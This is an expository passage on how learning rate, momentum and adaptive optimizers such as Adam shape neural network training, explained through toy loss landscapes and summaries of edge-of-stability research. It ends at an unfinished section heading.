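Let the floor slope down by 0.01 for each unit of y. Each step then moves the weights to a point where the floor is 0.0001η lower. The table gives the average loss relative to the floor's height at the starting point.

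| Learning rate | Step 2,000 | Step 2,020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.0300 | 0.0298 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 after step 2,000 | 0.0300 | −0.0167 |

At step 2,000 the run with small steps (0.01) has a much lower loss, but the run with large steps is ten times further along the valley. Twenty small steps are then enough to bring the second run down from the walls. The first run would need about 19,000 steps to reach the same loss.

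*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this picture to explain a learning rate schedule for training language models. Many developers lower the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, which requires them to fix the length of training in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule instead raises the rate, holds it constant for as long as the developer likes, and lowers it quickly at the end. The loss stays higher than with a cosine schedule during the constant phase, then drops sharply during the decay, often to a lower final value than the cosine schedule reaches.

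In their account, the loss landscape of language-model training resembles a steep valley with a river at the bottom. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the valley walls while they move quickly downstream, and decaying the rate lets them settle near the river. They define the river as a curve on which the gradient points along the direction of least curvature. They proved that, under certain assumptions, full-batch gradient descent converges to the river and follows it, while SGD keeps bouncing between the walls as it gradually moves downstream.

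The sharp drop at the end is weak evidence for this account, since noise and a sloping floor produce it even in a valley with parabolic walls. A more specific test measured the loss on straight lines between checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The loss formed a single convex dip between two checkpoints from the constant phase and fell smoothly between two from the decay phase. These measurements are the language-model counterpart of Xing and colleagues' measurements. They suggest that these checkpoints lie in one valley, but they don't show whether training crossed a barrier before the first of them.

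The picture also led to the prediction that, if the weights keep moving downstream during the decay, training can resume without discarding that progress. In the usual version of the schedule, developers who want to continue after a decay return to the last checkpoint from the constant phase. Wen and colleagues instead continued from the decayed model and raised the learning rate again. They tested this on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, saving a finished model after 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The results were better than those of the usual version for the same amount of computation, and comparable to those of separate runs with cosine schedules tuned for each length.

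To explain why text would produce such a landscape, Wen and colleagues propose that predictable tokens, such as those that complete a fact, form the gentle slope of the river, and that tokens with many plausible alternatives create the steep hillsides. In a simple model where each token depends only on the one before, training learned the predictable tokens while the learning rate was constant and improved the predictions for uncertain ones as the rate decayed. The curvature of cross-entropy is consistent with this explanation, since it is highest where the network's predictions are least certain.

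The theory simplifies the geometry by assuming that one direction has low curvature and all the others are much steeper. In the small networks that Song and colleagues measured, however, only a few directions are very steep and a vast number are flatter. The valley floor is then a broad surface on which training could take many routes, and the proofs for a single river do not determine which one it takes.

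In the toy valley, the learning rate affects only speed. Ten steps at 0.01 move the weights as far along the floor as one step at 0.1, and both runs pass through the same places, so a large learning rate doesn't let training reach solutions that small steps would miss. The constraint on batch sharpness suggests that real networks are less simple. A high learning rate also keeps training out of regions that are too sharp for it, and decaying the rate relaxes that limit, though how the curvature of language models responds has to be measured on those models. Two runs on a broad floor could then move apart because of their different learning rates, even if neither crosses a barrier.

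## Problems where the step size decides which solution is found

In the toy valley with a single sloping floor, gradient descent with a large or a small learning rate passed through the same places at different speeds. This may not hold when there are two separate minima, because a learning rate can be stable at one and unstable at the other.

### A sharp minimum beside a flat one

Suppose the loss depends on one weight, x, and at each point equals the lower of two parabolas. The first, 20x², has its minimum at x = 0 and a curvature of 40. The second, 2(x − 2)², has its minimum at x = 2 and a curvature of 4. The parabolas cross at about x = 0.48, forming a ridge of height 4.6 between the minima.

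Near the sharp minimum, each step multiplies the weight's distance from it by 1 − 40η. At η = 0.04 this factor is −0.6, so a run that starts nearby converges to the minimum. At η = 0.06 the factor is −1.4, so the run moves away. Near the flat minimum the factor is 1 − 4η, which is 0.76 at η = 0.06, so the run can converge there. The table shows a run at η = 0.06 that starts close to the sharp minimum.

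| Step | x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.14 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −0.27 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 2.95 |
| 5 | −0.54 | 5.79 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3.11 |
| 7 | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 0.001 |

Gradient flow from the same point converges to x = 0. No chain of small improvements leads from there to x = 2, but the run with large steps reaches x = 2 within 20 steps. This run contradicts both the claim that gradient descent stays in the same valley and the claim that the loss falls at every step.

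Whether the run leaves a minimum depends on curvature, not on which minimum has the lower loss. If we raise the second parabola by 1, the ridge shifts a little but every x in the table stays the same, so the run leaves a minimum with zero loss and settles in one with a loss of 1. If we lower the second parabola by 1 instead, the same steps take the run to a better minimum.

The crossing would also be easy to miss in an experiment. By step 5 the oscillation has raised the loss to 5.79, which is higher than the loss at the ridge. The next step crosses the ridge, but because it starts from a higher loss, it would not count as crossing a barrier under the rule that Xing and colleagues used.

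The example leaves out self-stabilization, which in a network can often end the oscillation before the weights leave their valley.

### The large-step theorem

In *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2023) proved that the same thing happens in a class of landscapes with any number of weights. Each landscape has a sharp region around a local minimum, and everywhere else it slopes towards a global minimum. They define this slope precisely using one-point strong convexity, a condition that holds with strength m if, at every point, the gradient's component pointing away from the minimum is at least m times the distance to it.

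Let m be the strength of this pull towards the global minimum outside the sharp region, and S an upper limit on the curvature there. Let k be the strength of the pull towards the local minimum inside the sharp region. The theorem requires k to be greater than 2S²/m, and it requires the two minima to be far enough apart. If the learning rate satisfies

2/k < η ≤ m/S²

then full-batch gradient descent from a random starting point converges to the global minimum with probability 1. At a small enough learning rate, a run that starts inside the sharp region converges to the local minimum instead.

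For the two parabolas, m and S are both 4 and k is 40, so the window runs from 0.05 to 0.25. The lower limit ensures that the sharp region expels the weights, and the upper limit ensures that every step outside that region brings them closer to the other minimum.

At η = 0.06, the condition requires the distance between the minima to be about 19 times the width of the sharp region. The parabolas are much closer together than that and gradient descent still escapes, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Some condition of this kind is necessary, however. Mohtashami and colleagues give a counterexample in which the sharp region lies at the bottom of the wide valley itself. Gradient descent leaves the region, slides back in and leaves again, without ever settling.

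The proof depends on slopes and distances, not on the heights of the minima, so it would equally show that large steps can take a run from a better minimum to a worse one. Large steps reach the global minimum only because it lies on the flat side in this class of landscapes. The conditions also require the slope to reverse abruptly at the edge of the sharp region, as it does on the ridge between the parabolas. Mohtashami and colleagues do not claim that neural networks belong to this class.

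A second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that gradient descent steps over a bad region without landing in it. Gradient flow cannot do this because it passes through every point on its path. The bound increases with the learning rate and decreases with the volume of the region. It also weakens exponentially with the number of weights, unless the region's share of the total volume shrinks just as fast.

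### Is it the step size or the noise?

A larger learning rate also amplifies the noise in SGD, which could explain a better result at a large rate. Ten small steps on ten different minibatches partly average out their errors, while one step ten times as long has the full error of a single minibatch. Mohtashami and colleagues restored this noise with small steps by using each minibatch ten times in a row before drawing the next.

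They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

- at a learning rate of 0.01 for 200 passes through the data;
- at 0.001 for 2,000 passes;
- at 0.001 with each batch repeated ten times, for the same number of steps as the second run.

The first run produced a clearly more accurate network than the second, although the second took ten times as many steps. Repeating batches narrowed the gap but did not close it, and without momentum it did not help at all. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 categories. So extra noise explains at most part of the larger steps' advantage.

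Another experiment removed the noise. Mohtashami and colleagues first trained the network at a small learning rate to bring it close to a minimum, then continued with full-batch gradient descent at either 0.001 or 0.01. At 0.01 the loss spiked, and the weights moved in a different direction. When the researchers cut the rate back to 0.001 after 400 steps, the weights continued along the new path instead of returning to the old one.

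They interpret this as an escape from a local minimum, but one of their own measurements casts doubt on that. They computed the loss along straight lines from the start of the small-step run to points on the large-step path. The loss rose along the lines to the first few points, as expected during a spike, but it fell along the lines to later points, so no barrier separated those points from the start. In the catapult model, too, a straight downhill line led to a solution that gradient flow did not reach. The experiment is good evidence that step size changed which solution the run reached, but much weaker evidence that the run escaped a local minimum.

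### Threshold neurons

Two sets of weights can be far apart and still compute nearly the same function. *Learning threshold neurons via the edge of stability* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the learning rate changes the function the network learns.

Their task is to find a weak signal among many noisy inputs. Each example has d = 200 numbers. One of them, at a random position, contains a signal of +3 or −3, and all of them contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The network has to report the sign of the signal. It has only three adjustable weights:

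output = a₊ Σ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a₋ Σ ReLU(−xᵢ + b)

The bias b determines how large an input must be to contribute. If b is −2, inputs between −2 and 2 contribute nothing, which removes most of the noise. A unit that filters out small inputs is called a threshold neuron.

If b is zero and a₋ = −a₊, the output is proportional to the sum of the 200 numbers. The signal contributes 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so the network is right only about 58% of the time. With b at −2, the signal contributes about 1.1 on average and the other inputs add noise of about 1.5, which raises the signal from a fifth of the noise to about 70% of it.

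Ahn and colleagues found that training lowers the bias only if the learning rate is large enough. To explain this, they approximated the early part of training with two quantities, the bias b and A = d(a₊ + a₋). Write g(b) for the average of ReLU(z + b) when z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Close to A = 0, a step multiplies A by

1 − ½ηd²g(b)²

and lowers b by an amount roughly proportional to A². The bias therefore never rises, but it moves only while A is away from zero.

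The bias b starts at zero, where g(0)² is 1/(2π), so the multiplier is above −1 if η is below 8π/d², or about 0.00063 for d = 200. Below this rate, A shrinks to zero before b moves noticeably, and b ends within order 1/d² of zero. Above it, A oscillates, and each swing pushes b further down. As b falls, so does g(b), until the multiplier returns to the stable range and the oscillations die out. This is another case of self-stabilization, in which the change in b lowers the curvature.

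Setting the multiplier to −1 gives the highest bias at which the swings can stop:

| Learning rate (d = 200) | Final bias in the simplified model |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 0.00079 | −0.09 or lower |
| 0.0025 | −0.49 or lower |
| 0.01 | −0.90 or lower |

In experiments with the three-weight network, Ahn and colleagues gave every run the same gradient-flow time, so runs with smaller steps took proportionally more steps. The bias and the accuracy still changed abruptly near the predicted step size.

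In the simplified model, the loss is the same everywhere on the line A = 0, which is the level floor of a single valley, so no barrier is involved. A run with small steps stops near b = 0 because the gradient there is zero, and training it for longer would not help. The gradient for b is nonzero only on the valley walls, which a run with large steps reaches by oscillating.

The simplified model covers only the early phase, and Ahn and colleagues leave open how the full network behaves over a whole training run. But they saw biases fall steadily at larger learning rates in a bigger two-layer network and in a ResNet-18 trained to separate two categories of CIFAR-10 images.

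*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) proves a related result for SGD. Under an assumption about how large the errors remain on some examples, SGD with a large learning rate learns a weak feature that many examples share, while a small rate leaves the corresponding weight near its starting value. The difference appears during the first pass through the data, which visits the examples in a fixed order, so neither random wandering among minima nor a choice between finished solutions can be the cause.

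### Comparisons at the same training loss

If two runs stop at different training losses, their solutions may differ because one run is further along. To avoid this, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, trained copies of a network from the same initial weights at many learning rates, with full batches, until each reached the same loss. They did this for fully connected networks, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer.

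When the learning rate was too small for a run to reach the edge of stability before it got to that loss, the solutions all had nearly the same sharpness and overall weight size as the gradient flow solution. As the learning rate increased further, the final sharpness fell in line with 2/η and the weights grew larger.

They explain the effect with a model trained on a single example, and two weights are enough to show how it works. The network's output for inputs z₁ and z₂ is w₁²z₁ + w₂²z₂. Suppose the correct function is z₁ + z₂, and the example has inputs 1 and 3 and target 4. Any pair of weights with w₁² + 3w₂² = 4 fits it perfectly. Each such solution has sharpness 16 + 24w₂², so solutions that rely more on the second input are sharper.

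Gradient flow from small equal weights ends close to w₁² = 0 and w₂² = 4/3, because the larger input makes the second weight grow faster. That solution has a sharpness of 48. The table lists the stable solution nearest to it for each of three learning rates.

| η | Limit on sharpness (2/η) | w₁², w₂² | Squared distance from the correct (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50 | 0, 1.33 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 1, 1 | 0 |
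| 0.10 | 20 | 3.5, 0.17 | 6.9 |

All three solutions have zero training loss and lie on one connected curve, but they are different functions. A moderately large learning rate finds the right one in this example, and a still larger rate overshoots to something worse than gradient flow's answer. (Actual runs stop near the limit instead of exactly on it, and at very large rates they may diverge.)

On real data, Matveev and colleagues found that the smallest learning rates never gave the lowest test error. In some settings, the error kept falling as the learning rate increased. In others, most clearly with squared error on 5,000 handwritten digits, it fell and then rose.

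In *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) report accuracies for larger image classifiers. They also used full-batch gradient descent, and trained every network until it classified more than 99.99% of its training images correctly. The two datasets were the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an enlarged version with ten cropped or mirrored variants of each image.

| Learning rate | VGG-19, 50,000 images | VGG-19, 500,000 images | ResNet-20, 500,000 images |
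|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.09% | 78.12% | 83.66% |
| 0.2 | 68.36% | 80.63% | 85.62% |
| 0.4 | 70.53% | 81.73% | 86.06% |
| 0.8 | 73.41% | 82.88% | 86.53% |
| 1.6 | 72.70% | 84.01% | 86.95% |
| 3.2 | 73.56% | 84.07% | 87.32% |

The percentages are accuracies on images outside the training set. At a learning rate of 6.4, training diverged. The networks match in training accuracy but may differ in training loss, because two networks that classify everything correctly can still have different cross-entropy losses. Wang and Roberts did not measure the stability threshold for these networks, and they expected all the rates they chose to be unstable, so the table compares large steps with larger ones. On smaller tasks, where they did measure the threshold, accuracy was roughly flat below it, improved sharply above it and dropped at the highest rates.

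*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) reports full-batch experiments on networks with one input, where the learned function can be plotted. The fitted curve went from simple to complex as the learning rate fell, and at the lowest rates it began to overfit, following chance features of the training examples.

For language models, the closest comparison comes from fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about one billion weights each on conversations with an assistant, and tracked the training loss and scores on six tests of general ability. Every model lost some general ability, and those trained with larger steps had lost more at the same training loss.

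The models also differed internally. Rofin and colleagues measured the angle between the main directions of a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. At the same training loss, larger learning rates gave larger angles, and most of the difference arose early in training. Along each of the first 100 updates, the angle grew in proportion to the length of the step, while each additional unit of length reduced the loss by less. Longer steps therefore changed the model more for each unit of improvement.

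This cannot be the whole explanation. On a parabola, two runs that descend the same side from the same point to the same loss have moved the same distance, whatever their step size. Runs with larger steps can end further away only if they overshoot or move in directions that hardly affect the loss. Rofin and colleagues did not establish which of these occurred, or whether the runs crossed any barrier. They also compared only training losses, so their result does not show which learning rate gives the best assistant.

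Flatness may not explain why models with the same loss perform differently. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported language models with identical loss but different accuracy on later tasks, and attributed the difference to training's tendency to reach flat minima. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this idea on fine-tuned models. A measure of curvature fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, but among models with the same loss, it did not reliably predict which performed better.

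### Where large steps do worse, or no better

Large steps can also keep a run at a point that small steps would leave. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems in which the noise of SGD has this effect. For example, a model might have one weight w and a loss of ½cw², where c is 1 or −1.2 with equal probability at each step. The average curvature is −0.1, so w = 0 is the top of a hill, and full-batch gradient descent moves away from it at any learning rate.

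At a learning rate of 0.1, each SGD step multiplies w by either 0.9 or 1.12, with equal probability. The product of these factors is 1.008, so w typically grows and the run slowly escapes the hilltop. At 0.5 the factors are 0.5 and 1.6, whose product is 0.8. Growth by a factor of 1.6 does not make up for an equally likely halving, so w typically shrinks by about 11% per step and the run converges to the hilltop. The run converges there for learning rates between about 0.17 and 1.38. Above that range it escapes again, but only because the steps have become unstable.

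Ziyin and colleagues describe this as a worst case. It requires the noise to vanish exactly at the hilltop, which they suggest might happen in a deep network when all its weights are zero. It still disproves the idea that larger steps always make bad points easier to leave.

In other cases, small steps match large ones if training runs long enough, as they did for the convolutional network of Lewkowycz and colleagues. Longer training did not close the gap for the ResNet-18 of Mohtashami and colleagues. The network, the noise or the training schedule could explain why the results differ, but no experiment described here separates their effects.

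Explicit regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss to discourage unwanted solutions, may replace some of the effect of large steps. Wang and Roberts point to Geiping and colleagues (2022), who used it to train classifiers to state-of-the-art accuracy on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. Wang and Roberts report similar accuracy with large learning rates alone. This suggests that the two methods have some of the same effect, but a proper test would compare the same network trained with small steps and a penalty, and with large steps, at the same training loss.

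## Momentum and Adam

Most of the runs described so far used plain gradient descent or SGD, but developers usually add momentum or use an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Both methods reuse gradients from earlier steps, so the claim that the optimizer uses only local information has to cover derivatives along the recent path as well as at the current weights.

### The stability threshold with momentum

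The standard version is heavy-ball momentum, also known as Polyak momentum. It keeps a velocity v with one entry for each weight, and updates the velocity before the weights:

vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ₊₁

The momentum coefficient β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0 this is plain gradient descent, and a common setting is 0.9.

On a steady slope, the velocity grows until the tenth of it lost at each step equals the new contribution from the gradient. The weights then move by η/(1 − β) times the gradient at each step, ten times as far as without momentum. Across a steep valley, the gradient changes sign at every step, so successive contributions partly cancel and the weights move by only η/(1 + β) times the gradient, about half as far as without momentum. Momentum therefore speeds up travel along the valley and damps the swings across it.

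The damping raises the stability threshold. On a parabola with curvature a, the threshold is the point where the weight alternates forever between x and −x. When the weight arrives at x its velocity is 2x, and the next velocity has to be −2x. The update rule gives −2x = 2βx − ηax, so ηa = 2 + 2β, and the threshold is

(2 + 2β)/η

At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 this is 380, compared with 200 without momentum.

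That comparison understates the difference, because the run with momentum also moves ten times as far per step along gentle slopes. Plain gradient descent would need a learning rate of 0.1 to move as fast, which would lower its threshold to 20, one nineteenth of the threshold with momentum.

A variant called Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point to which the current velocity would carry the weights. Its threshold is (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)), or about 136 at the same settings. This is lower than plain gradient descent's threshold of 200 at the same learning rate, but nearly seven times its threshold of 20 at the same speed.

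Neural networks also reach these thresholds. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained a network at η = 0.01 with several amounts of each kind of momentum. Each time, the sharpness rose to the predicted value and levelled off. They repeated this at β = 0.9 with two fully connected and two convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using both squared error and cross-entropy. The sharpness either stayed just above the threshold or oscillated around it, slowly in some runs.

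With small batches, much of this extra tolerance disappears. At η = 0.005, the batch sharpness plateaus described earlier were about 760 for large batches and 40 for small ones. The large-batch value matches the heavy-ball threshold, 3.8/η, while the small-batch value matches 2(1 − β)/η, the threshold for plain gradient descent with the same effective step size, η/(1 − β).

### Can momentum carry a run over a barrier?

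A common picture of momentum is a heavy ball rolling through the landscape, fast enough to get over bumps that would stop gradient flow. The picture is partly right, and one can work out its limits from a smooth model of a ball with friction. Write u for the ball's velocity and γ for the strength of the friction:

dθ/dt = u

du/dt = −γu − ∇L(θ)

The total energy is the loss plus the kinetic energy, ½‖u‖². The loss changes at the rate ∇L·u, and the kinetic energy at the rate u·(−γu − ∇L). The terms with ∇L cancel, so the total energy changes at the rate −γ‖u‖² and never increases.

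A run that starts at rest has no kinetic energy, so its total energy equals its starting loss. Friction can only reduce that total, so the loss can rise and fall but never exceed its starting value. The ball can cross a bump lower than its starting point if friction leaves it enough speed, though the height it can reach keeps falling as it loses energy. So momentum can violate both steady descent and the same-valley claim, even when the steps are infinitely small.

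Heavy-ball momentum approximates this model in time steps of √η, with friction (1 − β)/√η and kinetic energy ‖v‖²/(2η). With β fixed, friction grows as the learning rate shrinks. At β = 0.9, it is 1 when η = 0.01 and 10 when η = 0.0001. When friction dominates, the ball moves slowly downhill, much as gradient flow would, and momentum with β = 0.9 has little effect beyond multiplying the learning rate by about ten.

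The loss ¼(x² − 1)² has two equally deep minima, at −1 and 1, with a bump of height 0.25 between them. The table shows a run that starts at rest at x = −1.8, with η = 0.1 and β = 0.9.

| Step | x | Loss | Kinetic energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.80 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −1.40 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| 2 | −0.90 | 0.01 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 4 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
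| 8 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 18 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The run crosses the bump between steps 4 and 5. By step 18 its total energy is below 0.25, so it cannot cross back, and it settles at x = 1. Plain gradient descent settles at x = −1 with the same learning rate and diverges at ten times that rate. In the smooth model, a ball released at x = −1.3, where the loss is 0.12, would never reach the other side.

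The weights can also coast only a limited distance. If the gradient drops to zero with β = 0.9, the remaining steps add up to nine times the last step before the drop, so momentum helps only with bumps that are narrow compared with the recent steps.

The total energy in the table rises from 1.04 to 1.24 at the second step, which the smooth model forbids. This is an effect of finite steps, and a version of the descent lemma says when they are safe. Write d for the current step and d′ for the previous one. Since η∇L = βd′ − d, the loss changes by at most

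(β/η)d·d′ − ‖d‖²/η + ½S‖d‖²

where S is an upper limit on the sharpness along the step. The product d·d′ is at most half of ‖d‖² + ‖d′‖². It follows that the loss plus (β/2η) times the squared length of the latest step cannot rise as long as S is below 2(1 − β)/η. The bound also covers the points in between, so under this condition a run that starts at rest cannot jump over a barrier higher than its starting loss.

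At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the condition requires a sharpness below 20, while full-batch training drives it up to 380. Between these two values, the loss can rise above its starting value even when the run is stable. For example, on a parabola with curvature 300, a weight that starts at rest at x = 1 moves to −2 on the first step, which quadruples the loss. The later oscillations die out. Cohen and colleagues also note that momentum can raise the training loss even when the optimizer is stable.

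Minibatch noise removes the guarantee because it keeps adding energy. An error of variance σ² in the gradient adds ½ησ² to the kinetic energy on average. Where the loss is flat and β = 0.9, the kinetic energy levels off at about 2.6ησ² in each direction, because friction then removes energy as fast as the noise adds it. That is 0.026 if η is 0.01 and σ² is 1. A noisy run could in principle cross a barrier of any height, but crossing one much higher than this energy would take a long series of errors that happened to push the right way.

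### Catapults with momentum

Momentum also changes what happens once a run becomes unstable. *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults* reports experiments on nonlinear networks and on linear diagonal networks, simple models in which each input has its own chain of weights. At large learning rates, momentum produced large catapults that ended at much flatter minima than gradient descent found.

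The stability threshold cannot explain this, because heavy-ball momentum permits sharper solutions than plain gradient descent at the same learning rate. The paper's hypothesis is that momentum prolongs self-stabilization, which seems plausible from the update rule. The push towards flatter regions has the same sign on both walls of the valley, so it builds up in the velocity. At β = 0.9, a push causes only a tenth of its total movement in the same step and the rest in later steps. The weights can therefore keep moving towards flatter regions after the oscillation has begun to shrink. The paper supports the hypothesis with theory and experiments in a toy example, and with experiments alone for linear diagonal networks.

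### How RMSProp and Adam set their steps

A single learning rate suits some weights badly, because gradients can differ in size by many orders of magnitude. RMSProp, an adaptive optimizer without momentum, deals with this by keeping a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient. At every step it does two things for each weight, whose current gradient is g:

1. It updates the average: ν → β₂ν + (1 − β₂)g².
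2. It moves the weight by −ηg/(√ν + ε).

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Adam adds momentum by keeping a second running average, m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, and using m in place of g in the second step. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so the standard version of Adam scales them up early in training to compensate.

Dividing by √ν makes the step length nearly independent of the gradient's size. If one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.01, both move by about η per step. Under plain gradient descent, the first would move a thousand times as far as the second.

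This affects the argument that training needs a slope towards a distant solution, because Adam can turn a very faint slope into movement at full speed, although it can't create a slope where there is none. To produce full-speed movement, the slope must be large compared with the minibatch noise. If a weight's gradient averages 0.001 and minibatch noise makes it fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.01, then √ν is about 0.01 and the weight moves in the right direction at a tenth of full speed on average.

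With very small steps and no momentum, RMSProp still reduces the loss steadily, because each weight moves against its own gradient. But the weights move at different relative speeds than they would under gradient flow, so even without any instability, RMSProp follows a different path and may reach a different solution.

### The adaptive edge of stability

Large steps destabilize adaptive optimizers as well. If we hold ν fixed for a moment, Adam is heavy-ball momentum with a separate learning rate for each weight. What matters then is the preconditioned sharpness. To compute it, write p for a weight's value of √ν + ε, divide each entry of the Hessian by the square root of the product of the two p values for the weights concerned, and take the largest eigenvalue. For a single weight with curvature a, it is a/p. The threshold is

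(2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

which is 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. (Adam averages gradients instead of adding them up, so its learning rate already corresponds to the speed along a steady slope. This is why the factor of 19 appears directly.)

This threshold might not have applied to real Adam, whose ν keeps changing. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, tested it by training a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full batches. The preconditioned sharpness rose to the threshold and stayed there at every learning rate and every β₁ they tried, even at β₂ = 0.9, where ν changes quickly. Results were similar for three convolutional image networks and eight variants of adaptive optimizers, except that at extremely small learning rates the preconditioned sharpness sometimes settled below the threshold.

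With minibatches, the preconditioned sharpness settles lower, much as the sharpness does under SGD. When Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large image dataset, the preconditioned sharpness came close to the full-batch threshold with the largest batches and stayed further below it with smaller ones. They also trained transformers to translate English into German, with a warmup of 40,000 steps. The preconditioned sharpness first rose to the threshold or just below it, then fell with the threshold as the learning rate increased. One of the two transformer designs became unstable late in the warmup; its preconditioned sharpness and loss both spiked, and training failed.

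Under Adam, however, the raw sharpness of the fully connected network kept rising after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off. To find out why, Cohen and colleagues took the values of ν from the middle of one run and retrained the network from scratch with those values frozen. The raw sharpness then mostly stopped rising at the edge. Ordinary Adam gets into sharper regions because it keeps adapting ν.

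The adaptation works even on a parabola, where the curvature is constant. Suppose RMSProp minimizes ½x² with η = 0.1, β₂ = 0.9 and negligible ε, starting from x = 0.01 and √ν = 0.05. The curvature is 1, so the preconditioned sharpness is 1/√ν. It starts at 20, exactly the threshold 2/η.

| Step | x | √ν | Preconditioned sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.011 | 0.048 | 21.0 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 24.2 |
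| 6 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 25.2 |
| 8 | 0.090 | 0.047 | 21.3 |
| 9 | −0.080 | 0.053 | 18.9 |
| 11 | −0.048 | 0.057 | 17.6 |
| 13 | −0.031 | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| 16 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 20.5 |

While the gradients are small, ν shrinks, so the steps get longer relative to the gradient and the preconditioned sharpness rises above 20. The oscillation then grows, and the larger gradients raise ν, which brings the preconditioned sharpness back below 20. The weights stay in the same valley and only the scale of the steps changes, whereas in self-stabilization the weights have to move somewhere flatter.

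### Loss spikes

Full-batch Adam sometimes produces large spikes in the training loss, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to this instability. They examined 200 steps of training in detail at two learning rates. At the smaller one, 0.00005, the run went through the same cycle as in the table while the raw sharpness kept rising. At the larger one, the raw sharpness fell too, so the run had moved to a flatter region, as in a catapult.

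The delay in ν helps explain how large the spikes can get. At β₂ = 0.999, the new squared gradient has a weight of only 0.001, so a single step can double ν only if the gradient is about 32 times √ν. At β₂ = 0.9, a gradient of about 3.3 times √ν is enough. In practice, several large gradients in a row raise ν together, but the oscillation can still grow larger when β₂ is close to 1. Adam also recovers slowly from a large catapult at β₂ = 0.999, because √ν takes about 1,400 steps to halve even if the gradients vanish.

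The solution also depends on which of the two corrections dominates. Cohen and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 until its loss reached 0.1. Lower learning rates and lower values of β₂ both led to sharper solutions, and the networks with higher values of either setting did better on new data. They speculate that a fast-changing ν resolves each instability before the weights have moved to a flatter region. At comparable training speeds, Adam also ended at much sharper solutions than heavy-ball momentum. The limit on sharpness that excludes some solutions for plain gradient descent is therefore much weaker for Adam.

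### Curvature in the direction of movement

Preconditioned sharpness can be misleading. Fong and Yang (2026) point out in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* that it can be large in a direction in which the weights do not move. If a weight's gradient stays at zero, its ν decays towards zero and its preconditioned curvature grows, but the weight does not oscillate. Fong and Yang define the active curvature as the preconditioned curvature along the direction of the preconditioned gradient, scaled so that the threshold is always 2.

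They compared the two measures on a residual network trained with full batches on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Without momentum, the preconditioned sharpness stayed well above its threshold, although the network kept training. The active curvature remained close to 2 for most of the run. They found the same in several other kinds of network whenever Adam was at the edge of stability.

Their proofs describe a feedback loop like the one in the table. On a loss that curves in only one direction, RMSProp can stay above or below the threshold by any fixed margin for only a limited number of steps. Adam complicates this, because some runs above the threshold still move towards the minimum if position and momentum are mismatched. For general losses, they prove a result only without momentum and under several assumptions, and they leave noisy gradients to future work.

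The active curvature also determines how successive gradients are related. For RMSProp on a quadratic, take the product of two successive gradients, with each weight's contribution divided by its √ν + ε. Relative to the same product of the first gradient with itself, this equals

1 − W

where W is the active curvature. At W = 2 the ratio is −1, so the gradient largely reverses from one step to the next. Fong and Yang looked for such reversals in fully connected, residual and recurrent networks, vision transformers and GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019. They trained the language model with full batches on the same 64 sequences of text. In all these networks successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, often for long stretches, and yet the loss could keep falling smoothly.

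They conclude that most of the movement is a rapid oscillation around a slowly moving centre, and that progress comes from the movement of the centre. Where they computed the loss halfway between successive weights, it was smoother and typically lower than at the weights themselves. As in Xing and colleagues' measurements on SGD, the lower loss at the midpoint suggests that the weights swing across a valley.

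### The average path of an adaptive optimizer

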